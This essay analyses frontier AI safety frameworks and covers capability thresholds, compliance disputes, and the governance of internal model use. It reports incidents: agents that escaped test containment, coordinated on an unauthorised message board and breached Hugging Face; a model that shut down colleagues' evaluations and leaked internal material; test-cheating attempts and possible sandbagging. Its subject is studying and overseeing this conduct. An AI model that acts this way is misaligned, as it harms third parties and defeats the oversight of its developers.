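The rule requires the lower end of the exact confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, which is meant to keep the decision from depending on a single lucky run. It doesn't, because one success is always enough to trigger the rule. A model with a true success rate of zero can never succeed, so a single success rules out zero. With one success in ten runs, for example, the lower end is 0.25%.

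A model that succeeds once in 100 attempts would set off this trigger in about 10% of ten-run tests. A more worrying model, which succeeds once in 20 attempts, would fail to set it off in about 60% of them.

One remedy is to require the lower end to be above some positive rate. If that rate were 5%, a model would need three successes in ten runs to trigger the rule. GPT-5.5 had two, so it would not have triggered this version, but the result would still depend on a single run. Running more tests would help reduce both errors.

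There is also a case for keeping the simple rule and stating it openly. One success proves that the model can do the task, and an attacker is not limited to ten attempts. At a 5% success rate, an attacker who made 50 independent attempts would succeed at least once 92% of the time, provided the failures didn't alert the defenders. Safeguards applied after one lucky success are therefore probably worth the money.

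A first completion is a late trigger, however. Anterola and colleagues point out that the first completion coincided with OpenAI's High designation for GPT-5.5, but OpenAI had already treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in February, when it completed none of its ten runs. The proposal is only a minimum. Anterola and colleagues also suggest separate, higher triggers for discovering unknown flaws and for attacking well-protected targets, because a model can be much better at one than the other.

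### How OpenAI's Critical threshold worked for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's experience with GPT-6 Astra is the clearest example so far of a cyber threshold in operation. The company's framework had not settled how to respond to a Critical model, so OpenAI had to work that out in August 2026.

On 6 August OpenAI concluded from expert assessments and several days of tests that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, which was still in development. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Without waiting for proof, the company restricted the model's access to networks and tools, strengthened the protection of its weights, and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements. It also began monitoring the model's written reasoning during training and tests so that staff could interrupt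 risky actions, and said it would work with government agencies and safety organisations to test the model.

On 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company announced that Astra met the threshold. The evidence came from several kinds of test:

- Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws in V8, a browser component, that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two unknown flaws along the way.
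- In work led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the user's computer when the browser opened a file.
- It also combined several flaws in a well-protected operating system to turn an ordinary user account into one with full control.

The designation required OpenAI to guard against people misusing the model and against the model taking harmful actions that nobody had authorised, both during development and before release. In tests with prompts designed to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave the models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by breaking into the systems around the test. With its usual safeguards switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs and Astra in none. How reassuring Astra's result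 is depends on the number of runs, as it does in the network test.

According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company judged these protections sufficient and released Astra on 3 September, with its most advanced cyber abilities limited to selected users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the stronger safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

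The threshold clearly affected OpenAI's conduct. The company acted on uncertainty while the model was still in development and published the result before the release. The threshold's contribution to the delay is less clear. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks because its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July. It held back a larger training run for future versions of Astra until 28 August, when new security requirements were in place. It might have done much of this without any threshold.

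The case also shows that the definition is open to interpretation. It refers to flaws "of all severity levels" in "many" critical systems, while the expert work OpenAI described covered a browser and an operating system. It is reasonable, and more cautious, to conclude that a model with these abilities could do the same elsewhere. But a company that wanted to avoid the designation could have argued from the same results that two systems are not "many". OpenAI also announced in the same post that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient, so outsiders could not examine the first judgement before the company made the second.

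### What can go wrong with the tests

Tests often become too easy to distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one, as Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench shows. Anterola and colleagues rejected Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, because the best models already solve about 93% of it. Tests can reach this point quickly. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models had gone from completing just over 10% of apprentice-level cyber tasks in early 2024 to completing half of them on average, and the report predates the 2026 results on the network attack.

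Thresholds can also stop being useful once a model reaches the highest one. The European Union's Code of Practice calls for developers to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Astra has reached the higher of OpenAI's two cyber levels. Unless OpenAI has defined another level elsewhere, its scale no longer shows what further ability would require more protection.

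Results also depend on how much computing power the testers use. In the network attack, performance rises steadily each time the token budget is multiplied, with gains of up to 59% between 10 million and 100 million tokens and no sign of levelling off. A model that fails ten times at 100 million tokens may succeed at a billion. Fixing the budget makes results comparable between companies, but criminals can spend more if the target is valuable enough. It would be better to test at several budgets and report how fast performance rises, so that a company could estimate what a richer attacker would get.

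A harder problem is that some models can recognise a test. In Anthropic's biological trials, Claude Opus 4.6 helped experts slightly less than its predecessor and made more critical errors. Anterola and colleagues suggest that the model may really have been less useful, that the difference may be noise, or that the model may have noticed the trial and held back. The scores don't show which explanation is right.

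A model can fail a test on purpose, but it cannot fake the ability to take over a network if the scoring is sound. A success is therefore good evidence that the model has an ability, while a failure is weaker evidence that it lacks one. This matters for any safety case that depends on what a model cannot do.

Given these problems, Anthropic has stopped trying to specify the tests beforehand. In version 3.4 of its policy, the company says it can't yet give detailed advance notice of which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It calls instead for a strong argument that the risk is low, and acknowledges that developers may disagree about what makes an argument good. This avoids tying a company to a test that may be useless by the time the model is ready, but it also gives up much of what makes an advance rule checkable. A company could keep some of that benefit by naming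 its current tests and trigger values, with a rule for publicly replacing them when they are no longer useful.

### Triggers based on computing power

Lawmakers often use a simpler measure, the number of calculations used to train a model. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, and California's Senate Bill 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶. A developer can estimate this number before training starts, and a model cannot lower it by behaving differently in a test.

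But the number measures how much computation went into training a model, not what the model can do. Training methods improve, so the same ability takes fewer calculations each year. Anthropic's policy gives a hypothetical example of a threefold improvement in efficiency. A developer could then use about 3.3 × 10²⁵ calculations, well below California's threshold, to match a model that once took 10²⁶. The count also excludes the computing power used to run the model, which made such a difference in the network attack. Distillation can also give a small model some of a larger one's ability with relatively little computation.

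A compute threshold is best used to decide which developers must test their models. It spares small companies the expense of testing models that are very unlikely to be dangerous. It should not decide which safeguards a model needs, and a law that relies on it needs some way to cover dangerous models below the threshold.

### Triggers based on risk

A government or company could also set a limit on the risk itself, for example a maximum expected number of deaths per year. This is closest to what people care about, and it would account for safeguards and release conditions as well as the model's ability. Senate Bill 53 already defines catastrophic risk in terms of harm, as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

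The risk is hard to estimate. For cyberattacks, experts can check their estimates against records of breaches and losses, even if the range is wide. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues note that there have been effectively no successful sophisticated attacks in modern times, so experts have to guess at every part of the calculation and have no record to check their guesses against. A company under pressure to release could easily choose favourable guesses. Current estimates of expected harm are reliable enough for little more than helping to decide where to set capability thresholds, which is how Anterola and colleagues use them. They leave the release decision to a fuller assessment.

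### Triggers based on the pace of progress

Automated AI research fits neither the test-based nor the risk-based approach well, because its main effect would be to speed up everything else. All three companies therefore have thresholds that refer to the speed of AI progress. Google has one for models that have accelerated progress substantially beyond historical rates, and another for models that can fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress that is plausibly due to automation, or a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. OpenAI's refers to a new generation of models arriving in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months.

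Anterola and colleagues show that the OpenAI and Anthropic figures are closer than they look, because both put a company 12 months ahead of the trend. A company makes two years of progress in one year at twice the trend pace, and 15 months of progress in three months at five times the trend pace. The researchers propose a common minimum of progress at least five times as fast as the trend for at least three months.

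The Epoch Capabilities Index measures progress by combining many tests into one score. On Anthropic's own version of the index, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145 and Mythos Preview, released 134 days later, scored 161, a pace of about 44 points a year. From Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the pace was about 16 points a year, so the more recent progress was about 2.7 times as fast, well short of five times.

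It was faster than the doubling in Anthropic's threshold, but 134 days is much shorter than the year over which Anthropic defines a doubling. Anthropic must also find it plausible that automation caused most of the acceleration, and a rise in test scores cannot show that, because the company might have bought more chips. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its earlier threshold for automated research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

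The bigger weakness is that scores lag behind progress, because a model's score reflects the work that went into building it, before the model could do any research itself. By the time the scores show that progress has accelerated, the company already has a model that may accelerate it further. Delaying a release would also delay the public evidence. The company can see sooner how much of its research the models are doing, but outsiders learn this only if the company reports it. Google's framework allows Google to use such internal information when judging whether a model has reached the threshold.

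## What does a company's framework have to contain?

A capability threshold defines when a company has to act. The rest of the framework must specify what the company will then do, who decides, and how anyone can check that it kept its promises. This requires ten parts: scope, a test schedule, safeguards tied to each threshold, conditions for halting, a named decision-maker, a channel for dissent, outside review, publication, a plan for incidents, and rules for amending the framework.

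### Scope and test schedule

The scope is the range of dangers, models and uses that the rules cover. If it is too narrow, a company can keep every promise in its framework and still release a dangerous model. Anthropic's policy had no threshold for hacking when the company tested Claude Mythos Preview, so the policy did not cover the decision to withhold the model. A company can also narrow the scope later. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI's April 2025 revision no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

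No framework can cover every harm, and Anthropic deals with some through a separate usage policy. But a company that leaves a harm out of its framework should say which other rules cover that harm.

The scope also has to include the product as customers will receive it. Ziosi and colleagues point out that what a frontier model can do depends on how people prompt it and on the tools and other systems connected to it. A company that tests only the bare model and then releases it with a web browser and a code editor has not tested the product it released.

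A framework needs a test schedule, because without one a company can keep a promise to test by testing only once, or only after launch. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers behind the frontier, calls for a full evaluation of any model trained with at least four times the effective compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in training methods) of the last model evaluated. It also calls for an evaluation at least every six months. The first rule covers new, larger models, and the second covers older models that have improved through further training or better tools.

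More frequent testing isn't always better. Anthropic began with a three-month interval between tests and doubled it in 2024, because its teams were repeating evaluations when they could have been improving them. A framework also needs to set how hard testers must try, since a half-hearted test will find little. Under METR's template, they must try as hard as a malicious actor who had the model's weights, which could mean training the model further on harmful tasks.

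### Safeguards and conditions for halting

A framework has to tie safeguards to each threshold, because otherwise nothing has to happen when a model crosses one. In METR's template, for example, a company whose model crosses the threshold for chemical and biological weapons must protect the model's weights against most cybercriminals and insiders. Before giving outsiders access, it must also have refusals or filters strong enough to deny malicious users meaningful help. At the threshold for automated AI research, the company must protect the weights against the best state hackers, and it must have a safety case before its own staff may use the model.

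A company can write these requirements as a list of controls or as a result to achieve. A list is easier to check but goes out of date. Anthropic now considers a fixed list too rigid for future models and asks for a strong argument that the risk is low. A framework that takes this approach has to specify how strong the argument must be. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk, but the critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that the sections on safeguards generally set no level of assurance and so commit the company to little.

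A minimum standard is a workable compromise. Anthropic, for example, promises to keep its filters against chemical and biological weapons at least as robust as the first version, whatever else it changes. A reviewer with access to the first and current versions could test whether it has kept that promise.

The framework must also define when the company will hold back a release, and when it will stop development, if the safeguards aren't ready. The two need separate conditions because holding back a release doesn't prevent theft of the weights or harm that a model does inside the company.

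A promise to halt is easy to evade if it has no deadline, since a company can keep training while it builds safeguards. METR's template gives the company four weeks from the start of an evaluation to confirm that its security matches the model's abilities. If the company can't confirm this in time, it must stop frontier development until it can.

Anthropic's current commitments to delay are much narrower. They apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automated AI research, and only in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic must then match their precautions. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but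 admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either of the two situations applies. Outsiders can hardly enforce a commitment that depends on what a company knows about its rivals, and the company may struggle to follow it.

### Decisions, dissent and outside review

A framework should name a decision-maker. Otherwise, a release can go ahead because nobody stopped it, and nobody is accountable for it afterwards. METR's template makes one named person responsible for running the tests in good faith and keeping safeguards in line with the results. Anthropic's equivalent is the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out its policy.

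A framework has to give staff a way to object, because the people who run the tests are often the first to see that the evidence is weak, and their managers may want the launch. Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches anonymously and choose who receives the report from options that include an executive who doesn't answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. For a report about that officer, at least one recipient must sit on the board. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports. Anthropic also promises to protect reporters from retaliation and not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop people from raising safety concerns in public.

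This channel covers only breaches of the policy, so an employee who thinks the policy itself allows a dangerous release has no breach to report. Anthropic does, however, collect internal criticism of each Risk Report and pass it to the board. What staff can object to also depends on how much of the reports they can read. Until July 2026, the policy entitled all employees with regular clearance to read the unredacted Risk Reports. Anthropic now guarantees that access to at least 200 people and gives other staff with regular clearance a version with minimal redactions. It cites the sensitivity of some material and the company's growth as reasons for the change.

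Outside reviewers are useful because employees share the company's assumptions and its interest in a launch. METR's template requires a third party to approve the company's safety argument before the company trains a more capable model, whereas Anthropic's reviewers can only comment. Anthropic must commission a full review only if a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits so much that readers can't judge its conclusions. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to publish their comments. By then, the chief executive has normally approved the report. Anthropic says it is working toward earlier reviews.

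Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. Misalignment is the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Claude's review may catch errors, but a model is a poor independent judge of the case for trusting it.

### Publication, incidents and amendments

Publication lets outsiders compare a company's conduct with its promises. The company has to publish its test results and describe its safeguards, as well as publish the framework, and it needs a deadline for doing so. METR's template allows a company to publish its capability reports up to two weeks after commercial release, which is too late to influence the release decision. Some secrecy is legitimate, since a full account of a biological test could help an attacker. Anthropic's policy now requires it to disclose the existence of every redaction in a Risk Report.

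A company also needs a plan for when a released model causes harm or a safeguard fails. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* divides this work into detection and triage, investigation, mitigation and response, and reporting to outsiders. OpenAI (2026) published the document in May to explain how its practices fit the new laws in California and the European Union. Its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

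An incident plan for a hosted model, the only kind a company can suspend, should also specify who may suspend it, how quickly, and what evidence would allow it to return. Otherwise staff who discover a serious flaw have to look for somebody willing to cut off paying customers. Anthropic's policy contains no such procedure, though the company says it handles some obligations in separate documents.

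Finally, the framework needs rules for how it can be changed. Without them, a company can lower a standard just when it would have to meet it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to keep the company to its public mission. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect. METR's template requires a committee to approve changes two weeks before adoption, but it too requires publication only on adoption.

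Neither rule gives outsiders time to object. A better rule would let a company tighten its framework immediately, but require it to announce any weakening several weeks ahead and to judge models already in testing by the old version.

Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic defended the company's freedom to amend its policy in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that Anthropic had always had this freedom and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He conceded that readers could easily have thought the company was binding itself. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was also rewriting its framework.

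### How complete the published frameworks are

In the December 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR checked twelve companies' frameworks for nine elements.

| Element | Frameworks that include it | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for released models | 12 | None |
| Accountability | 12 | None |
| Procedure for updates | 12 | None |
| Protection of model weights | 11 | Naver |
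| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
| Timing of evaluations | 9 | Cohere, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Effort to draw out full capabilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |

Companies most often leave out the elements that would burden them, such as a halt or a demanding test. All twelve frameworks include accountability, but METR defines this as an intention to set up internal and external oversight, so a company can meet the definition without giving anyone the power to stop a release.

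METR's entry for Anthropic in the row on halting development is also out of date. It is based on version 2.2 of the company's policy, which still contained the promise to pause. The current version promises a delay only in two narrow situations, which may not be enough to qualify for that row.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) from the organisation SaferAI assessed how much the twelve frameworks commit each company to do. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process. They scored each company on every criterion and published each of the 780 scores with quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

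Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would score 54%, so a typical company could triple its score without inventing anything. The difference is largest in governance, where the median is 20% and combining the best practices would score 75%. Companies have less excuse for this gap than for the others, because they can borrow audit and oversight arrangements from older industries, but not a reliable way to measure the risk from a frontier model.

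The commonest gaps concern matters that a framework has to settle before its thresholds can mean much:

- Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for dangers that nobody has yet listed.
- No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it will accept. Many thresholds rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition attached.
- For the loss of human control over a model, companies typically described research directions where the researchers wanted safeguards.
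- Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

Stelling and colleagues also found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like a pause, and that some commitments had weakened between versions without a clear justification. When a company doesn't publish a log of its changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible correction from a retreat.

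The study's percentages are based on what a company writes down, and the company may do more or less than that. The scoring involves judgement, and the criteria come from an earlier proposal led by one of the researchers, Siméon Campos, so a company that rejects the proposal could also reject its score. The researchers say that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The specific gaps are more useful than the totals because a reader can check each one against the quoted text. Anthropic's score also predates the February 2026 rewrite of its framework, which removed some commitments and added new governance rules.

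### Who can stop a release

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a Risk Report is adequate and whether the training or release plans that depend on it may go ahead. Because the officer's duties include approving such decisions, the officer's refusal should block a release, but the policy has no rule for what happens if the two disagree.

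The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally learn of the decision after the two officials have made it. A Risk Report needs their approval only when "marginal risk" plays a major part in the case for going ahead, meaning the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the danger that other companies' models already create. The extra approval makes sense because this argument could justify almost any release if rivals are careless enough. But the policy names nobody outside management to judge whether the argument has played a major part.

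Since Anthropic revised its policy in April 2026, the Trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the choice of reviewers. It can therefore expose a bad decision, but the policy gives it no general power to stop one. The board must approve any change to the policy's text, but Anthropic can release even its most capable model without the board's approval unless the marginal-risk rule applies.

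OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). An internal Safety Advisory Group advises it, and the board can reverse the decision. The group also reviews and approves the descriptions of possible harms that the thresholds are based on. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) described a safety review before each stage of a model's development and release. It said that a board committee oversees the process and that the Safety Advisory Group "may" take part in the review, which makes the group's involvement optional. If somebody else chooses which cases the group sees, a difficult case can bypass it, so the framework should list the models that must go to the group.

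Google DeepMind's framework is clearer about what must be in place before release than about who is responsible for it. It requires a safety case before the external release of a model that reaches its cyber threshold. But Stelling and colleagues gave only four of the twelve companies any credit for having a dedicated executive risk officer, and neither Google DeepMind nor OpenAI was among them. Anthropic scored 75%, and Cohere, G42 and Microsoft scored 25% each for mentioning a related role. The researchers could not tell from most frameworks who had the final decision or a veto.

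A board that is only told about decisions can still dismiss the chief executive, but that is a drastic response to a disagreement over test results, and it comes after the release. A company could instead let its safety officer suspend a release until the board has heard both sides. If the officer is wrong, this would delay the release by a few days.

### Disputed compliance: GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI allegedly released GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards its High cyber rating required. The rule at issue, quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, is that a High model must have "robust and effective safeguards that sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm" before release.

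This wording gives a critic very little to check. If a critic complained about a missing safeguard, OpenAI could argue that the others had reduced the risk enough. The critic could reply that the remaining risk was too high, but would need the company's internal tests to prove it. The wording would not resolve this disagreement even if both sides were sincere.

A tighter rule would name the safeguards that a High cyber rating requires and the test result each must achieve. For instance, readers can call GPT-6 Astra's 91.5% refusal rate a pass or a failure only if OpenAI set the required rate beforehand. With each release, OpenAI could also publish a checklist that marks any required safeguard it left out and explains why. Any dispute would then be about an explanation that outsiders could read.

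### Disputed compliance: the Mythos Preview risk discussion

The dispute about Claude Mythos Preview concerns when Anthropic published its discussion of the model's risks. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy required the company to publish a discussion of how a new model changed its assessment of risk in two cases. The first was when it "publicly" deployed a significantly more capable model. The second was when it determined that a model in internal use posed significant risks beyond those of its public models, and it then had 30 days to publish. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, and the company published the discussion on 7 April, 42 days later.

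A post titled *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that the company probably broke the first rule. On 7 April Anthropic announced that it was giving Mythos Preview to a group of launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations. It said that many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. In the system card published that day, Anthropic wrote that it must publish a discussion when it releases a significantly more capable model, and treated this duty as applying to Mythos Preview. The post argues that if a release to selected organisations counts as public, the launch partners' earlier access should have counted too, which would make the discussion weeks late.

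In the comments, a reader defended Anthropic, arguing that "public deployment" naturally means that members of the public can use the model, which was never true of Mythos Preview. The passage in the system card might have been left over from an earlier draft, written when the company still planned a general release.

If a release to selected partners isn't public, as this defence holds, then Anthropic wasn't late, but its policy had a bigger fault. Version 3.0 had rules for models in internal use and models open to everyone, but it would have had none for a restricted release, which Anthropic had just chosen for its most capable model.

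The post's author is less sure about the 30-day rule. The 30 days began when Anthropic "determined" that the model posed significant added risk, and the policy set no deadline for determining this. If Anthropic did so after 8 March, or never did, the discussion was on time. Whether the added risk was "significant" was also debatable, since Anthropic's discussion called the risk from misalignment "very low, but higher than for previous models". The author asked Claude Opus 4.6, which found a strong case that the rule applied. The author thought Claude had overstated the case, and that "significant" could simply mean large.

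The delay probably did little harm, and the author calls much of the dispute nitpicking, but also argues that a company that can't reliably follow an easy checklist is unlikely to do better with hard judgements under pressure. That is a fair concern about any framework, since the hard judgements will come when a release is most valuable.

Clearer wording could have prevented both arguments. The policy could define public deployment as any access by people outside the company, except contracted testers. The 30 days could run from the first internal use, which has a date, and Anthropic could decide before then whether the rule covers the model. The policy could also replace "significant" with a comparison, requiring Anthropic to publish if its own risk rating rises in any category.

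In version 3.3, in May, Anthropic revised the rules on when it must publish a separate analysis of a model. In the current version, it compares a new model with every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. The rule for internal use covers a model that "could pose" greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Each Risk Report must also discuss whether certain past decisions to use models internally still appear reasonable. But the 30 days still begin when Anthropic makes its determination, and the policy still doesn't define "publicly deploy".

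## Should the rules cover internal use as well as public release?

A rule that applies only at release lets a company run a model on its own systems for as long as it likes beforehand. Anthropic's staff, for example, had been using Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks when the company announced it. Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents during this internal use, nearly all with early versions. In one, a researcher asked the model to end a single evaluation, and it shut down all similar evaluations other staff were running, despite specific warnings to be careful. In another, it posted internal technical material on a public website against the user's wishes.

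Anthropic thinks the risk was manageable, but admits that it did not know how much risk these versions posed when it first gave them to staff. A check before public release would have come too late to help.

### Why internal use needs its own decision

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the governance of internal use, describes three ways internal use can differ from use by customers. The model may have different safeguards and permissions. Staff and other AI systems inside the company have privileged access to it. The company may also use it for especially valuable work, such as automating AI research. For example, a customer might receive a filtered model that can open only the customer's own files, while an employee might connect a less restricted version to the code used to train the next model.

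Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) is about this kind of danger. Staff use the company's Mythos Preview model for research, security work and training other models, sometimes without frequent human involvement. A model used this way could distort safety research, leave hidden weaknesses in the company's code or corrupt the training data of later models. Anthropic rated the overall risk as very low, but it found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, and said that this level of rigour would not be enough for more capable models.

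These dangers exist whether or not outsiders can use the model. A company can therefore make opposite decisions about internal use and public release, as Anthropic did when it withheld Mythos Preview from the public but kept using it heavily itself. Trustworthy staff make misuse less likely, but they can't be relied on to prevent harmful actions that nobody asked the model to take.

### The incidents of summer 2026

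In July 2026, AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-hosting site, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments had used an unauthorised message board.

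The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a message for other agents on an internal service |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission; around this time an OpenAI team notices some of the activity |
| 27 June | A security alert leads on-call staff to the activity, and they advise that the evaluation need not stop |
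| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of the internal service, and takes it offline |
| 7 July | Hacking evaluations resume |
| 8 July | Agents regain access to the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity and connects it to the attack |

No release gate would have applied to the main model, because OpenAI had no plan to release it. The behaviour also began during training, two months before the attack.

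OpenAI had several chances to stop the Hugging Face breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described them as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. The decision of 27 June is the hardest to defend, because on-call staff let the run continue after tracing the alert to a hacking evaluation in which agents were leaving messages for one another. The leaders who handled the outage eight days later didn't know how significant those messages were.

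Some of this is easier to see in hindsight, since a note left for another agent doesn't look like preparation for an attack. Unauthorised internet access is a much clearer warning sign, and a company can write a rule about it in advance.

Anthropic also disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. There too, the harm came from testing.

A third case went better because OpenAI found problems with a model trained for very long tasks while only a limited number of staff could use it, and was willing to pause their access. The model had failed in ways that existing tests had not caught. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company built new tests from these failures, began monitoring whole sequences of actions and gave users more control before restoring limited access.

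### The case for an earlier gate

*The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026, Brennan Center for Justice) argues that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models "behind closed doors" as well as public releases. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) draws the same conclusion from the summer's incidents. It cites a report that AI companies are investigating tens of thousands of cases in which experiments went wrong, although that number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the cases were.

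Hugging Face bore much of the harm from OpenAI's test without having agreed to take part, so it is hard to treat internal testing as a company's private business.

Better containment would help, but it may not be enough. MacCarthy and Beier warn that a sufficiently powerful model might escape from even the best available test environment. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that researchers also said better security controls alone would not prevent such incidents. If they are right, the only safe decision will sometimes be to wait before training or running a model. OpenAI accepts part of this argument, acknowledging in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

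Checks on internal use also have to start well below the highest capability threshold. Under OpenAI's framework, only a Critical model needs more than security safeguards during development. The main model in the July attack was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which is weaker than the model OpenAI later classed as Critical.

### The case against

A company has to run a model to find out what it does, so a rule that forbade running a model until tests had shown it to be safe would also forbid the tests. OpenAI switched off some safeguards for the hacking tests to measure the models' full ability, which it needs to know before choosing safeguards for release.

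But the company can choose which safeguards to switch off. Refusals and filters interfere with a hacking test because they keep the model from attempting the task, while a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and alerts staff lets the test proceed. OpenAI already ran such monitors on many training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not on these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate may be generous, because OpenAI already knew about the incident when it improved its monitoring.

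Checks before internal use also slow safety research. OpenAI said that its response to the attack had caused significant costs and delays. In August, Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that many training and testing jobs would remain paused until the company had upgraded the systems they ran on. A long delay could leave safety researchers studying old models. OpenAI limited the delay to safety and alignment work by moving it to the secured systems first. A company can also give a small safety team access before other staff.

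The objection about verification is harder to answer, because customers notice a release but nobody outside a company can see whether its staff have started using a model early. Even after the Hugging Face attack, outsiders saw only part of what had happened. METR (2026) states that three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

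OpenAI also chose the period the investigators examined. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July, while Redwood Research (2026), which also published the investigators' report, gives it as 26 June to 13 July. Neither period covers May, when the training runs took place and a team noticed the activity. The public knows about the runs and what the team noticed mainly because OpenAI chose to describe them.

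Internal rules are weaker as public promises because outsiders can't easily see whether a company follows them. A company that ignores them may gain an advantage without its rivals knowing. The rules can still prevent accidents, which is reason enough to have them. A company should keep dated records of each approval, serious alert and decision to continue, so that these can be checked later. Without such records, a regulator would have little to inspect, even where a law imposes duties on internal use.

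### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

After the attack, OpenAI isolated the research model's weights, paused some training and restricted its research systems' internet access. It now requires monitoring of reasoning in all training and tests that give tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For models in the class of GPT-6 Astra, the requirement also covers any other use with tools. OpenAI also promised to test for misalignment throughout a model's life, including in models it uses only internally or to train other models by distillation.

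The most useful change is that OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the default from June, when the on-call staff needed a reason to stop the evaluation. The rule's effect depends heavily on which alerts count as severe, which OpenAI was still defining when it announced the rule. It was also still developing tools that would let staff shut down evaluations across the company, and clearer rules about who can order a pause.

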